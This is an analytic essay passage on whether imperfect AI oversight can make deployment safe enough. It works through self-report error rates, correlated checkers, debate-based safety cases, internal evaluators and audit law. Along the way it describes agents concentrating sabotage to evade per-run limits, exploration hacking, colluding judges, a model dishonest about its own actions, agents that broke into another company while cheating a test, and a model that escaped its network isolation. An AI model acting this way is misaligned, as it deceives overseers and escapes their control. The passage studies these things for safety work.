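The theorems of Gödel and Rice do not contradict any of the premises, because none of them requires a system to prove its own consistency or a single program to judge all others. The argument needs Premise 4 because a risk may still be too high after it has been lowered. Whether Premise 4 is true depends on the system and on what the system can affect.

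Writers on risk management generally assume premise 1. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers for a structured rationale for why a catastrophe is unlikely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

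In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) adds a practical reason to accept imperfect checks. A mature understanding of AI risks could take decades, so he recommends that companies try rough safety practices now, notice the problems and keep revising. He thinks this may be the best hope of removing most of the risk in time.

The fullest statement of the argument comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. They outline a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Training by debate would limit the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, further training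 during use would keep that share low, and the remaining errors would be tolerable in that setting. They conclude that this might be sufficient where a few mistakes are acceptable, but that current techniques do not yet make the argument strong.

### What an imperfect report is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of a system's outputs hide a violation of its instructions. The system's own reports flag 80 per cent of the violations, and also 5 per cent of the clean outputs. These rates are only for illustration, since measured rates for real models vary widely from test to test. Among 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

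| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

A flagged output has a 14 per cent chance of being a violation (80 out of 575), so most flags are false alarms. An unflagged output has about a 0.2 per cent chance (20 out of 9,425). Reviewers who recognise every violation among the flagged outputs would find 80, while 575 outputs chosen at random would contain about six. An outside check that independently caught half of the other 20 would leave 10 violations in 10,000 outputs, down from 100.

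The benefit comes entirely from the difference between the flagging rates for violations and clean outputs. If the system flagged only 5 per cent of its violations, the same rate as for clean outputs, flagged and unflagged outputs would each contain 1 per cent violations, and the reports would not help reviewers find them. If it flagged only 1 per cent of its violations, a flag would be evidence that an output was clean, and reviewers who checked only flagged outputs would find fewer violations than if they had picked at random.

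Reports with these error rates are also much less practical for rare faults. If one output in a million hides a violation, reviewers must check more than 60,000 false alarms for each violation they find. A flagged output is about 16 times as likely as an average output to hide a violation, but the probability is still tiny because violations are so rare.

### Errors that are not random

The 20 unflagged violations may do more harm than the 80 flagged ones. Suppose 99 of the 100 violations cause $1,000 of damage each and one causes $10 million. If the reports miss that one, catching 80 of the others prevents less than 1 per cent of the damage.

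Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting errors would do, so they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a highly competent adversary could cause. They rely on the setting to limit that harm. The research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives questions, works for a fixed period such as 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

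According to Buhl and colleagues, effective sabotage in this setting would take some minimum number of bad actions, and the agent errs too rarely to reach that number in one run. Whether this holds depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could sabotage one run in ten with the same average error rate, by taking 10 bad actions in that run and none in the other nine.

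The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors that holds within each run. To provide one, Buhl and colleagues would use debates to evaluate every action and retrain the agent at short intervals while it works. They also rely on the resets to keep the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

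Deliberate concealment would undermine the worked example in the same way. A system might report 80 per cent of its violations overall but none of those it was trying to hide. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.

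Overseers can reduce their dependence on such reports by keeping records that the system cannot change. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to store transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, so that investigators can compare what an agent reported with what it did. OpenAI also monitors its models' internal activations as the models produce each piece of text. Automated investigators then examine anything suspicious, together with the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

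A record that a system cannot alter is stronger evidence than the system's own account, but it helps only if somebody recognises the violation in it. For example, someone may read a transcript showing every step of an experiment and still not notice that the experiment is misleading.

### Checkers that fail together

Developers usually combine several imperfect checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. If each of four layers misses 10 per cent of violations and the misses are independent, one violation in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if 1 per cent of violations have some feature that defeats every layer, at least one in 100 gets through. A fifth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

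AI checkers could easily share a weakness, particularly if they have similar training. In the studies of AI judges, some models favoured outputs from their own family. Buhl and colleagues, whose method uses a model to imitate the human judges, consider the more serious possibility that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging. Human judges can share faults too. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that most people share.

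Oversight should combine checks that work in different ways, such as reading transcripts, analysing a model's internal activations and proving that a filter blocks certain actions. These checks can still share a weakness, so people have to test how often they fail on the same cases before multiplying their error rates to estimate how often all of them would fail.

A layer can also fail outright. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

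### What clean tests allow

A system that passes every test may still fail too often. If it fails each trial with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. At 95 per cent confidence, n trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above that level. After 3,000 such trials, a system might still fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day if it produced a million outputs daily.

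This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often doubtful. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as they widen from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

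Testers can find more faults by searching where they expect them than by sampling at random, and developers can then fix what they find. If the search finds no faults, it does not establish a 3/n limit, because the trials are not a random sample of the system's uses. How reassuring the result is depends on how well the testers can guess where the faults are.

Some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. This is the cycle of trial and revision that Karnofsky recommends, and it depends on people being able to correct the system after it fails.

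A system's clean record also applies only to that system. GPT-6.1 Astra's reports about its own actions were less honest than its predecessor's, so an overseer who relied on the older model's results would have overestimated the new one's honesty. New tools or wider access can make old results obsolete even if the model is the same. OpenAI therefore requires a new safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to outside users.

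Buhl and colleagues deal with change by continuing to evaluate and retrain the agent throughout its use. But retraining also changes the system, and they note that it may make the agent more capable. The agent could then do the same damage with fewer bad actions, so an error rate that was tolerable at the start might be too high even if it had not risen. A guarantee enforced by a verified filter would still hold after retraining, because it does not depend on the model.

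### Errors that people can repair and errors they cannot

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a low-stakes setting from Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its next retraining. For example, if an assistant's worst edit to a document costs $500 to undo, and developers retrain the assistant after every 100 edits, no more than $50,000 is at risk between retrainings.

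They also suggest a limit on how much worse the system does, over T decisions, than one that always acts as intended. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the share of decisions that are still wrong after successful training. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision. The first part shrinks as T grows, because continued training corrects errors that arise when conditions change. The second part stays at ρε′, because these are errors that training does not remove. If ρ is small, a developer can treat this as a running cost, like the cost of correcting a human employee's mistakes.

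The same error rate would be unacceptable if a single error could be catastrophic. In the worked example, 0.2 per cent of unflagged outputs contained a violation, so after about 330 such outputs there is an even chance that at least one contains a violation. That risk may be acceptable for drafts of letters, but if any violation could release a pathogen, nobody should use a system with that error rate. Testing could not show that the rate was low enough, since ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

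Buhl and colleagues accept that two of the four main claims in their safety case fail when the stakes are high. These are the claims that the setting tolerates errors and that developers can rely on correcting the agent during use. The first serious error may come before any correction, so developers would need assurance that an agent that behaves well in training will continue to do so afterwards. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking candidate actions before they take effect and finding ways to bring out bad behaviour during training, but say they are far from confident that this would be enough.

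OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so developers have to prepare before it happens.

The sufficiency argument is therefore convincing for repairable errors, provided that someone has measured the error rate and limited the damage each error can do. For irreversible errors, self-reports can give useful warnings, but they cannot establish premise 4, which requires either a reliable limit on what the system can do or a proof about the particular action that would cause the harm. If overseers have neither, they have good reason to hold the system back.

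People can also be wrong about which setting they are in, because the isolation around a model can fail. Mistakes made while training in an isolated environment seem repairable, since developers can delete a bad model and start again. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Mowshowitz might accept some damage to outsiders if the company could and would pay for it, but he distinguishes this from damage with no limit.

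How quickly people can intervene also matters. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order may take much longer. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An hour's delay hardly matters for a flawed research paper, but it could be far too long during an attack on a computer network.

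### Safety cases from developers

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch uses arguments from AI models as evidence, but never relies on a model's claim to be honest. The developer has to supply a proof that the debate method works and evidence that the human judges are reliable. The developer also needs evidence that the agent is not exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids certain strategies during training so that the training cannot reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust evidence that an agent is not doing this. The sketch also recommends that outsiders regularly verify that the developer is following its own rules for using the agent.

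OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

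Most of the evidence under these guidelines comes from the developer, including its reviews of training data, its alignment tests and its attempts to break out of its own sandboxes. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders review the safety case and any of them can veto the run, so the decision is not left to the team that wants to train the model. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

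These reviewers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, still work for the company whose model they are judging. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would be useful because blocked violations are evidence of how often a model may be attempting others that nobody notices. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system.

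### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

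ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organisations, each with a different task. Apollo Research assesses whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, while Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training. Their different methods make it less likely that all four will miss the same fault, but they all depend on OpenAI for access.

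Apollo's six-person team has four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The strength of the evidence for the third claim depends on the last claim. If OpenAI's monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, their finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there had been none.

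Evaluators get material that a company would not normally show outsiders, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they cannot access OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that such conversations show evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

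Publication is another point of dispute. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can state how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers therefore get some warning of what is missing, though they may still be unable to judge the conclusions for themselves.

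Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Faculty is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. Outside evaluation on those terms goes beyond self-assessment, but the company still controls part of what the public learns.

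### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone beyond voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315 as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

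The law relies heavily on developers' own assessments. Each large developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also publishes summaries of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must provide all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

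Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees this as a move from asking companies to describe their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended. But the audit still checks only compliance, so a developer that followed its framework exactly could pass even if the framework relied on tests that a deceptive model could evade. To detect that weakness, someone would have to examine the model and the tests as well as the company's procedures.

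Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties should test AI models directly for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. The Decoder reports that he wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Under this proposal, a developer could no longer decide on its own whether a model's risk is tolerable.

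OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of capability, and the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. To define the levels, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. It published its own models' scores as a contribution to a common standard, but the scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.
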